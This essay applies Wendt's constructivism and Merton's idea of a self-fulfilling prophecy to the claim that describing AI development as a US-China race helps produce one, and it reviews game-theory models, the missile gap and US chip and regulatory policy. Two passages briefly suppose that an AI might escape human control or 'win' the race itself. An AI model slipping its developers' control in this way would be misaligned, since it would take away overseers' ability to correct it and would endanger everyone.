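# Constructivism in international relations and the claim that AI race narratives are self-fulfilling

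## Wendt's argument that rivalry between states is made by their own conduct

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that describing AI development as a race between nations, chiefly the United States and China, may help bring such a race about. Their argument applies an older idea about how states become rivals.

The older idea belongs to constructivism, a school of thought in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Constructivists hold that shared ideas shape world politics more than material things such as weapons do, and that states form their identities and interests through those ideas. The political scientist Alexander Wendt gave this view its best-known form in *Anarchy is What States Make of it* (1992), published in the journal *International Organization*. Seven years later, he reworked the argument into a book, *Social Theory of International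 Politics*.

Wendt writes about states as if they were people, with fears and intentions. In 1992 he called the comparison "merely suggestive" and excused it as normal practice among scholars in the field. In 1999 he went further and wrote that "states are people too".

### Anarchy and self-help

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that independent states have no central authority over them, not that there is disorder. John Mearsheimer (1994) uses the word this way in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. Mearsheimer is a realist, meaning that he sees world politics as a struggle for power and security. Realists have long argued about how anarchy affects states.

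In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz treated anarchy as a permissive cause of war. Wars occur because nothing prevents them, but some state with its own reasons for aggression still has to start one. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he gave anarchy a much larger role. He now defined the structure of the system as anarchy and the distribution of military and economic capabilities, and argued that this structure was enough to push states into self-help, a condition in which each treats its security as its own responsibility and none identifies with the security of the others. On this account, states that ignore self-help do not last, so the survivors compete. Wendt's target is this later theory, called neorealism.

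Wendt accepts that modern states mostly live in a self-help world, but he denies that anarchy explains it. He points out that Waltz's two elements of structure, anarchy and the distribution of capabilities, are not enough to predict whether two states will be friends or foes, or even whether they will recognise each other's right to exist. The United States viewed British missiles very differently from Soviet ones. Canada and Cuba view American military power differently, though they stand in similar positions relative to it. In a later version of the example, 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. Wendt expects neorealists to agree about the weapons, but he objects that their definition of structure leaves out the reason for this difference.

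Wendt thought the missing factor was identity, meaning a state's fairly stable understanding of its role towards others. A state's interests follow from its identity. A professor has an interest in research and teaching because the role calls for them, and a state that sees itself as the leader of an alliance acquires interests in the same way. Wendt thought the end of the Cold War showed that states can also become unsure of their interests when they lose an identity. The United States and the former Soviet Union, he wrote, seemed unsure what their interests were once they had lost the hostility that defined them.

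### The first encounter

To explain where states' roles come from if anarchy does not assign them, Wendt imagines two actors, "ego" and "alter", meeting for the first time. Each wants to survive and has some material means, but neither has an inner drive for conquest or glory. One makes a gesture, such as an advance, a retreat or a show of arms, and the other has to work out what it meant. The other judges by the gesture's visible features and by what it would itself have intended by such a move, and it may be wrong.

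He then generalises the exchange into a model with five steps:

1. Something happens that requires state A to act.
2. A defines the situation, in the light of what it already believes about itself and about B.
3. A acts.
4. B interprets A's action and forms its own definition of the situation.
5. B acts.

A then interprets B's action, and the cycle repeats. Each round adds to the expectations the two states hold about each other, and those expectations shape the identities and interests they bring to the next round. If the rounds continue in the same way for long enough, the expectations harden. Two states that keep frightening each other learn to distrust each other, and each comes to define its own security in opposition to the other. Their interactions have then created a security dilemma that neither state began in, where anything one side does to protect itself alarms the other.

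Wendt uses contact with an alien civilisation to argue against the realist advice that ego and alter should assume the worst from the outset because a mistake could be fatal. He grants that people would be highly alert, but says they would not attack on principle. They would respond with force if the aliens arrived with a thousand ships and destroyed New York, but if a single ship appeared with what seemed to be a message of peace, they would probably try to reassure the aliens, if only to avoid making an enemy of a dangerous stranger. People act on the probabilities they assign, and they have nothing to base those on before the first gesture.

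The argument is logically sound, since hostility does not follow from anarchy alone, but it is a thin account of history. The real first encounters that Wendt lists in the 1999 book include the Mongols attacking medieval Europe and Europeans colonising other continents. He chose them to illustrate conquest, so they are not a fair sample, but he offers no peaceful ones, and in 1992 he remarked that a systematic study of first contacts would be interesting.

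### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt's 1992 article describes three possible security systems, which differ in how each state regards the security of the others. In a competitive system, a state counts another's gain as its own loss, and governments infer one another's intentions from their capabilities. In an individualistic system, states are indifferent to one another's security. They care much more about their own gains than about whether others gain more, which makes cooperation easier, though each is tempted to benefit without contributing. Both are self-help systems. In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all, and self-help ends even though there is still no government above them.

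Wendt's 1999 book describes three "cultures" of anarchy, each built around a single role. States regard one another as enemies in a Hobbesian culture, as rivals in a Lockean culture, and as friends in a Kantian culture. An enemy does not accept the other's right to exist as a free actor, and only weakness or outside force limits its violence. A rival accepts that right and may fight over territory or conduct, but it stops short of destroying the other side. Friends settle disputes without force and act together against threats. According to Dale Copeland's review of the book, *The constructivist challenge to structural realism* (2000), Wendt holds that the Hobbesian culture prevailed until the seventeenth century, that the Lockean has characterised the state system since the Treaty of Westphalia in 1648, and that the Kantian has appeared only recently, among democracies.

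Wendt argues that shared ideas can sustain conflict as well as peace. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a belief that they were enemies, and each acted on it in ways that confirmed the other's belief. A government that takes another state for an enemy tends to behave like an aggressor itself, even if it only wants to keep what it has. It plans for the worst case and watches relative military strength above everything else. If war looks certain, it has to be ready to strike first. To the other government, this conduct is good evidence of hostile intent.

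Wendt therefore wrote in the 1992 article that "realism is a self-fulfilling prophecy". He argues that realists, by treating self-help as a fact of nature, overlook how far competitive power politics creates the insecurity it is supposed to manage.

A self-fulfilling prophecy ordinarily means a belief that is false when people adopt it and becomes true because they act on it. Wendt uses the term more loosely, to include beliefs that were not false at the start. His example in the book is a traffic light. Drivers who agree that red means stop will stop on red, and each uneventful crossing confirms the agreement. He also says that if two states really do want to conquer each other, power politics is as much an effect of their conflict as a cause of it. His theory therefore supports the claim that hostile expectations, once acted on, produce conduct that confirms them. It does not show that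 the hostility was imaginary beforehand, and anyone who claims this about a particular pair of states needs separate evidence.

### Predators, and why rivalry lasts

Wendt makes a large concession to the realists. A state may turn aggressive because of domestic politics or past mistreatment, and others must then defend themselves or suffer for it. One predator "will best a hundred pacifists", he writes, because anarchy offers no guarantees. But he insists that the mere possibility of a predator has less force than an actual one, since the possibility may be remote.

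A predatory state does less damage where other states already identify with one another's security, because they defend whichever of them is attacked, and the system may survive intact. It prospers where they already distrust one another, because potential allies hesitate. This protection exists only among many states. Wendt accepts that in an anarchy of two, the predator's victim has to define its security in self-help terms, so his advice in that case is the same as a realist's.

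How other states can respond to a predator also depends on where its aggression comes from. If it comes purely from within, they can only destroy the predator or wait for it to change internally. Wendt thinks it more likely that the aggression comes at least partly from how others treated the state earlier, and he suggests Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as examples. In that case, reassurance may still work. He does not explain how a government facing a predator could tell which case it is in, and a wrong guess would be dangerous.

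Wendt acknowledges that rivalries can be hard to undo. A self-help system rewards competition and punishes generosity, so a state that stops competing may lose. States also have a stake in the roles they already play. Changing a role creates anxiety and breaks commitments to voters at home and allies abroad. Wendt expected the United States to give up its identity as leader of anticommunist crusades less readily than its identity as a promoter of human rights. He notes that a realist could therefore argue that the system is almost impossible to change now, even though states made it themselves.

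In his 1999 book, Wendt also offers a way to judge how hard a system is to change. States may follow the rules of a culture because stronger powers force them to, because doing so serves their interests, or because they have come to think the rules legitimate. The more deeply they have absorbed the rules, the harder change becomes, whether the culture is one of enmity or friendship. Wendt concludes, oddly but fairly, that realists, who think ideas matter little, should expect cultures to change easily.

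### Gorbachev and the practice of altercasting

Wendt's example of deliberate escape from a competitive system is Mikhail Gorbachev's "New Thinking", the Soviet foreign policy of the late 1980s. He acknowledges that it may have been partly improvised, but he analyses it as if it had been planned and divides the process into four stages.

First, agreement about the old identity breaks down. Soviet foreign policy had rested on Lenin's theory of imperialism, in which conflict between capitalist and socialist states is inevitable. By the 1980s the Soviet state could not keep up with the West economically, technologically or militarily, and its government was losing legitimacy at home. Western assurances that nobody intended to invade also made it less dangerous to change roles.

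Leaders can then re-examine the relationship and their own part in it. Gorbachev rejected the doctrine of inevitable conflict. More important, in Wendt's view, he recognised that aggressive Soviet conduct had helped to keep the conflict going.

The third stage is new conduct, for which Wendt borrows the term altercasting from social psychology. Altercasting means treating the other side as if it already had the role one wants it to take. A state's idea of itself partly reflects how others treat it, so treating it differently can begin to change that idea. It takes large, one-sided and binding gestures rather than words. Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and cut his forces more deeply than he asked the West to cut its own, to take away the Western "excuse" for distrust. He also cast Western governments as morally obliged to help.

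In the last stage, the other side has to respond in kind. If it accepts the concessions and offers nothing in return, the reformer has been exploited, and the experiment soon ends. If it rewards them, each side has a reason to go further, and over time the new roles may become as firmly established as the old ones were.

Altercasting, in Wendt's sense, is a deliberate technique for improving a relationship by taking a role and casting the other side in its counterpart. In Copeland's summary, the same mirror mechanism can reproduce a militaristic relationship as well as transform one. A state that consistently treats another as an enemy also invites it to act like one.

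### The realist objections

Mearsheimer's 1994 attack covers constructivists such as Wendt, postmodernists and others, whom he groups under the label "critical theory". His central complaint is that none of them can explain why some ideas come to dominate world politics while others disappear. When they try, he says, they fall back on material causes such as nuclear arsenals or changes in capitalism, which a realist would have cited in the first place.

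Mearsheimer finds the historical evidence just as weak. Critical theorists themselves accept that states behaved as realists expect from about 1300 to at least 1989. Some of them cite feudal Europe before 1300 as an exception. Mearsheimer responds with a detailed study by Markus Fischer, who found that feudal lords talked of unity and lawfulness while seizing territory, forming alliances and balancing against power much as modern states do. Mearsheimer also thinks realism can explain why Gorbachev gave up the Soviet empire. Economic and political crisis had made the empire too expensive, and nuclear weapons gave Moscow a cheap way to defend itself without it.

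The two men disagree less about Gorbachev than they seem to. Wendt lists the failure to match the West first among the things that undermined the Soviet consensus, and a realist would too. They differ over whether new ideas and Western reassurance also affected how Soviet leaders responded to that failure. The retreat from Eastern Europe is consistent with both accounts, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

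Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, replied by accepting all the assumptions behind Mearsheimer's pessimism: the system is anarchic, and states have some offensive power, cannot be certain of one another's intentions, want to survive and act rationally. He denied that insecurity and power politics follow from these assumptions. He argued that they arise when states also come to share an understanding of one another as threats, which states produce through their own conduct. When a state builds up its forces, others feel threatened and arm in turn. Reassurance, such as the Soviets offered in the late 1980s, moves the relationship away from rivalry.

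He also denied that constructivism predicts peace. Like game theory, it is compatible with both conflict and cooperation, and a long record of power politics shows only that states practised it, not why. This is a good answer to the argument from seven centuries, but it means that neither war nor peace can count as evidence for the theory. Support has to come from signs that officials changed their beliefs about another state because of how it behaved, and that their policy changed as a result. The 1992 article does not test for this, and Wendt himself describes its illustrations as "crude" and the question as ultimately empirical. In 1995 he could point to a growing list of empirical studies by other constructivists. Copeland, reviewing Wendt's book five years later, still found little evidence in it that would favour Wendt's explanation over its competitors.

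Wendt's 1995 reply also addresses uncertainty. "Possibility is not probability," he writes, adding that he cannot be certain of walking to class safely but goes anyway. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pedestrian who misjudges a stranger can sometimes turn to the police and courts, and anarchy is defined by the absence of such institutions. The stakes also differ, since a government may reasonably give more weight to a small probability of losing a major war than a professor gives to a much larger probability of being robbed.

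Copeland presses this point hardest, arguing that leaders cannot be sure what another state wants now. An aggressive state has reason to pose as a peaceful one, a problem that he says Wendt does not address, so cooperative behaviour may reflect a peaceful character or hide a hostile one. Even a correct judgement can go out of date, because states change through domestic events that foreign diplomacy cannot control. A government that trusts its neighbour today still has to consider what that neighbour might do if it became the stronger of the two. Copeland finds it ironic that constructivists stress that identities can change, since this gives a cautious leader reason to worry about any loss of relative power.

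Wendt's 1995 reply predates this criticism and answers only part of it. Other states can learn a good deal about a state's present intentions from sacrifices on the scale of Gorbachev's, because a state planning an attack would be slow to give up the forces and territory it needed. They can learn much less about the intentions of its next government. According to Mearsheimer, Russia abandoned New Thinking within a few years of Gorbachev's departure and adopted a military doctrine that emphasised the first use of nuclear weapons. Wendt had set aside domestic politics to isolate the effects of dealings between states. At the end of the 1992 article, he acknowledged that if domestic causes do most to form a state's identity, it becomes more reasonable to take that identity as given, as neorealists do, but he did not say how often that is the case.

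## How a story about an AI race could produce the race

Wendt wrote about states in general, and his main example was the Cold War. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote about a rivalry at a much earlier stage. They noticed that people increasingly described AI as a race for strategic advantage, sometimes in a military context and sometimes more broadly. They assessed the risks of both this narrative and an actual race, which between them could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They also asked how AI researchers should respond, and whether describing the development of powerful AI differently might encourage collaboration.

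They saw the talk of a race as partly a response to events. They wrote that it "also reflects real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

Later writers have put the claim more strongly. In June, Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published a collection of essays against the race framing, by contributors including the historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors hold that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

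### What a self-fulfilling prophecy requires

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He used it more strictly than Wendt, only for beliefs that are false at the start, and illustrated it with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so it fails, and the failure seems to prove that the rumour was true all along.

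In another of Merton's examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war eventually helps to cause it. Wendt described a similar cycle of action and interpretation 44 years later.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, made the definition more exact. One party believes something about another and acts on it, and the action makes the belief true. At least one of them also mistakenly thinks the belief merely reflected the facts. Biggs tests for this by asking what would have happened if the first party had believed something else. If a state expects an enemy to attack, and the enemy would have attacked anyway, the belief was correct but not self-fulfilling.

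One of his examples is closer to international politics than the bank is. Police who think a crowd is violent attack it. The attack changes the crowd's options, and the crowd fights back without ever accepting the police's opinion of it. Similarly, American conduct could lead the Chinese government to race by making racing the better choice, even if that government believes nothing Americans say about it.

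For the AI claim to hold, four things must therefore be true:

1. The story is not yet true when people start telling it.
2. The story changes what one side does.
3. The other side notices.
4. The other side's response makes the story true.

Checking the first condition requires a definition of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says an actor races if its main motive in developing AI is to go faster and so reach AGI before others do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. By this definition, a country that built AI very quickly for economic growth might not be racing. But motives are hard to observe, and people disagreed early on about the facts. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines that cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, said an AI race had "long since established itself" in practice.

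Biggs points out that it can be impossible to say what a party was like before others began to deal with it. He therefore also counts a belief as self-fulfilling if it is arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different reality. This broader definition helps with the United States and China, which had dealt with each other for decades before anyone spoke of an AI race, but it depends entirely on a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

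The second condition fails if a government uses the story to justify what it wanted to do anyway. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's main example, racial discrimination in the United States. Merton thought white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them less intelligent. Biggs suspects the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little.

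The fourth condition can fail because the other side may ignore the challenge or offer to negotiate instead of racing. Merton mentions "suicidal" prophecies, which lead people to act in ways that prevent the predicted outcome. A warning about an AI race could be one if it frightened governments into agreeing on limits.

If only the first condition fails, because the two sides were already racing, the story may still make the race faster or more hostile. This claim is weaker and easier to believe than the claim that the story created the race, and it fits better with the real shifts in strategy that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described. The difference matters in practice because abandoning the story might end a race that depended on it, but would only slow down a race that had other causes.

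Merton's bank is a poor guide to real banks. Biggs reviews studies of American banks from before federal deposit insurance and finds clear evidence that runs forced some banks to suspend withdrawals, but little evidence that they often ruined solvent ones. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed already differed before it from those that survived. Large depositors, who knew more about banks' finances, kept their money in the sound ones. So an explanation based on a self-fulfilling prophecy can be coherent and still be wrong about most cases, especially where some of the people involved are well informed.

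### A worked example

Suppose that two governments each decide whether to hold back or race, and that each values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and otherwise prefers to race. If *p* is the probability that the other side will hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3.

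A government that puts the probability of the other holding back at 0.8 will hold back too, because it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. If a story about a race lowers its estimate to 0.5, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. The other government sees this and races too, since that gives it 2 instead of 0. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and each can cite the other's conduct as proof that it was right to race.

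The story's effect depends on the starting probability. If the story had lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.7, the government would not have changed its behavior. A government that began at 0.6 would have been racing before it heard the story. Counting speeches about a race therefore reveals little about their effect unless one also knows how much the two sides trusted each other beforehand.

A story can also start a race without reducing trust, by making defeat look worse. Suppose the government comes to value holding back alone at −4 instead of 0. It will then hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 6/7, or about 0.86. If it still puts that probability at 0.8, it will race.

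Reassurance can help in all these cases, because the government would still prefer mutual restraint if it could count on its rival. If the rival gave up something significant, as Gorbachev did, the government's confidence could rise above the threshold again.

If years of rivalry lead each government to want the other to fall behind, the value of racing alone in the original table might rise from 3 to 5. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at any probability. Even a government certain that the other will hold back would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. The game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Reassurance would no longer work, because the governments would race even if they trusted each other.

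Rationalists, who take states' interests as given and study how states pursue them, can explain a race that starts because a government lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.5, since only its beliefs have changed. The rise from 3 to 5 is a change in what the government wants, and Wendt claims that dealings between states can cause such changes. Technology could also cause them. If AI offered a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly, the value of being the only one to race could rise even if the two governments regarded each other as before. Anyone who blames rivalry therefore has to show that the new interest came from hostile treatment rather than from the technology alone.

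If racing alone was worth 5 from the beginning, the story did not cause the race. At a probability of 0.8, the government would have expected 4.4 from racing and 3.2 from restraint, so it would have raced before anyone told it a race was under way. Much of the argument about AI is therefore about which game the two countries were playing in the first place.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on an online forum, offers one way to decide whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. It assumes that the first side to build superintelligent AI gains *W* at the other's expense, unless it loses control of the AI, in which case everyone loses *D*. If *q* is the probability of losing control, a side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If neither builds, both get zero. Building alone is therefore attractive only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The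 game is a prisoner's dilemma below that level and an assurance game above it.

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But if the harm of catastrophe only equals the benefit of victory, the threshold rises to 50%, and one reader objected that victory might be worth even more than that. The model also depends on what governments believe about the danger, which may differ from what the heads of AI companies say. A government that thinks the danger is negligible will see a prisoner's dilemma, and changing how people talk about China or the United States will not alter its choice.

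### Belief in a race and reasons to race

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, thinks there is no AI arms race but that believing in one is dangerous. In *Killer Apps* (2019) he wrote that each country was in more danger from a general rush to deploy unsafe systems than from falling behind. He developed the argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), using the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivalry drives two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4 or 5%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, and in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez he put AI's share at roughly 1%.

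These figures show that military AI spending was too small to produce an arms race in Wallace's sense, since doubling it would have added less than 1% to the 2020 budget. They do not show how fast it was rising, and a small share can still grow quickly. Most investment in AI is private and does not go into weapons. Scharre accepts that countries may be in a technology race, and describes their military competition as a security dilemma. For instance, if one military automates its decisions to react faster, others may feel they have to do the same.

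His warning about safety depends only on the second of the four conditions. A military that believes in a race may skip tests and have an accident even if its rival does nothing. His main example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. The case is good evidence that developers skip tests when they are rushed, but weaker evidence that talk of a race is what rushes them.

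Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes going fast from having a reason to go fast. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for draughts. Their effort does not make the event a chess tournament. She also imagines cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. In an earlier article for Time, she argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, so rushing could be a way to lose.

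A race narrative usually contains a claim that the other side is racing and advice to race too. If both sides act on the narrative, the claim comes true, but the advice may still be bad. In the worked example, suppose that a second racer added so much danger that mutual racing was worth −2 instead of 2. A government would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced, because holding back would be worth 0. Grace does not prove that the real incentives look like this, but she argues that people who use the race to justify risks to others, or to dismiss coordination as hopeless, have to show that the incentives are different.

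*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, goes further by calling the label "arms race" a performative act that helps produce the competition it is supposed to explain. The thesis draws on constructivism as well as realism, and so explicitly links the claim about AI to Wendt's tradition.

Philosophers call a statement "performative" when it brings about what it describes, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. Calling something an arms race works less directly. The thesis describes effects on budgets, military planning and industrial policy, which depend on officials acting on the label and foreigners reacting to them, so the claim has to meet the same four conditions as before. The thesis also argues that states may find reasons to cooperate when they see a race as a matter of survival. If so, the most alarming version of the label could encourage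 cooperation instead of the race its critics fear.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces the estimates behind this belief. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies thought it could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they predicted 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they concluded that there were only 10 to 25, and they later lowered even that figure. By October 1963, according to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), they had found that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM at just four launchers, all at one site.

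The belief was therefore false, as the first condition requires. But the two countries were already enemies and building missiles, so at most it could have intensified their arms race. Stoertz explains that the analysts could not see into most of the Soviet Union and decided that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. They also had some evidence against the belief. In early 1960, a *National Intelligence Estimate* described Soviet missile development as orderly, without signs of a "crash" effort.

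The Soviets encouraged the mistake. The September 1961 estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reported that their propaganda had "assiduously cultivated" an image of great ICBM strength. In this respect the case differs from that of Merton's bank, which did nothing to spread the rumour that ruined it.

The missile gap's effect on American conduct is harder to judge. Both critics and defenders of the government publicly cited the estimates when they compared Soviet forces with planned American ones, so the belief certainly affected the debate. The United States was also expanding its missile force. But in September 1961, when the agencies had just shown that the gap did not exist, they still expected the number of hardened American missile sites to multiply. Fear of a gap may have sped up the expansion but was not necessary for it.

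The Soviet force then grew from a handful of launchers to between 105 and 120 by October 1963. Much of the timing does not fit a response to the American build-up. The 1961 estimate judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and to press ahead with a better type. By December 1961 they had already begun building all 18 of the ICBM sites that American intelligence knew of in 1963. In 1962 they interrupted the programme, apparently for technical reasons. The 1963 estimate found no sign that they were trying to match American numbers, and rated large crash programmes unlikely.

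The American build-up may have had more influence later. Analysts in 1961 expected hardened American sites to have a growing effect on Soviet plans up to 1966, and analysts in 1963 predicted 400 to 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1969. All of these judgements come from agencies that had badly overestimated the Soviet force. By 1963 they could count launch sites fairly well, but they had to infer why the Soviets were building them. Soviet records of what leaders said about American missiles in 1958 and 1961 would be better evidence.

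## What the race story has changed in American policy

For nearly a decade, American companies, officials and advisers have cited a race with China when asking for public money, military contracts, trade restrictions or lighter regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped make the original claim about race narratives in 2018, traced this history with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in a 2026 preprint, *When the Chips Are Down*. Liu, a journalist, retold much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

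Their history bears on the second condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy, that the story changes what one side does. But it mostly covers requests, which a government can refuse or grant for its own reasons. It also comes from critics of the race story, so it helps to compare each request with what the government then did.

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles reacted at once. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS compared the AI contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. The same year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later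 concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument to oppose regulation in 2018, when senators questioned him about Facebook's handling of personal data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors. In the same answer, he accepted that companies should get special consent for such features, so he was asking for light rules rather than none.

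The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the story official standing in 2021. Congress had created the commission, and former Google head Eric Schmidt chaired it. Its members warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Although they believed in a race, they still wanted agreements with the rival, and asked Washington to seek a promise from China and Russia that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

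The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, growing about 31% a year from a very small base. These figures are evidently based on a narrower count than Scharre's.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Earlier restrictions had started with particular firms, but the new rules targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this a decisive shift. The administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rules by citing China's military, its weapons of mass destruction and its human rights abuses. Three weeks before those rules were issued, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must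 keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

Accounts differ on how much the fear of losing a race to AGI motivated the controls. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about misuse of AI became a worry that China might reach AGI first. Transformer also counts AGI among the motives, but reports that senior officials became much more concerned about it after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls. If that timing is right, the fear explains the later tightening of the controls better than the original decision.

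### Chip controls as securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone declares that something people value is in mortal danger, but the attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim, which allows measures the audience would normally have resisted. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) concludes that securitisation largely drives the comparison between today's AI rivalry and the Cold War.

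The chip controls fit this pattern in part. Schmidt's commission warned that American technological and military leadership was in danger, and the White House was the audience that mattered. The controls were also exceptional in scope, because Washington acted alone and applied them to foreign companies as well as American ones. But the procedure was ordinary. The Commerce Department used powers that Congress had already given it, and it cited military risks, not national survival. Some of the audience had also helped write the warning, so they did not need a dramatic speech to persuade them. Jason Matheny, for example, worked for the commission before he moved to the White House, where he was one of several officials behind the controls.

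### The campaign against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The campaign got the result it wanted, but Newsom's veto message did not cite competition with China, so there is no clear sign that the race argument led to the veto.

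Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the president had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung" American companies. Given the timing, R1 can hardly have been the reason for the decision.

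That March, OpenAI sent the new administration its proposals for a national AI plan. According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) quotes the company's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind the resulting policy, that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

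The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July. It opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposes removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Much of this matches what OpenAI and other companies had asked for, though the plan also backs research into how AI models work and how to test them for dangers to national security.

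The race argument failed in its most ambitious use. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but the Senate vote is a large exception.

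### Counting the story and testing its effect

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made an early attempt to measure the story's spread. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of articles using this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's AI plan. Most writers used the frame to explain events. Among Americans who used it to call for change, the largest groups came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

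The definition covered companies competing for staff as well as nations competing for power, so the 2015 peak does not show that talk of a race with China was fading. The study gives more evidence about who wanted to use the frame than about whether it worked. It also concluded that the arms race narrative obscured more than it revealed. Several officials behind the 2022 controls had nonetheless worked at CSET, so people could evidently favour keeping chips from China without liking the narrative.

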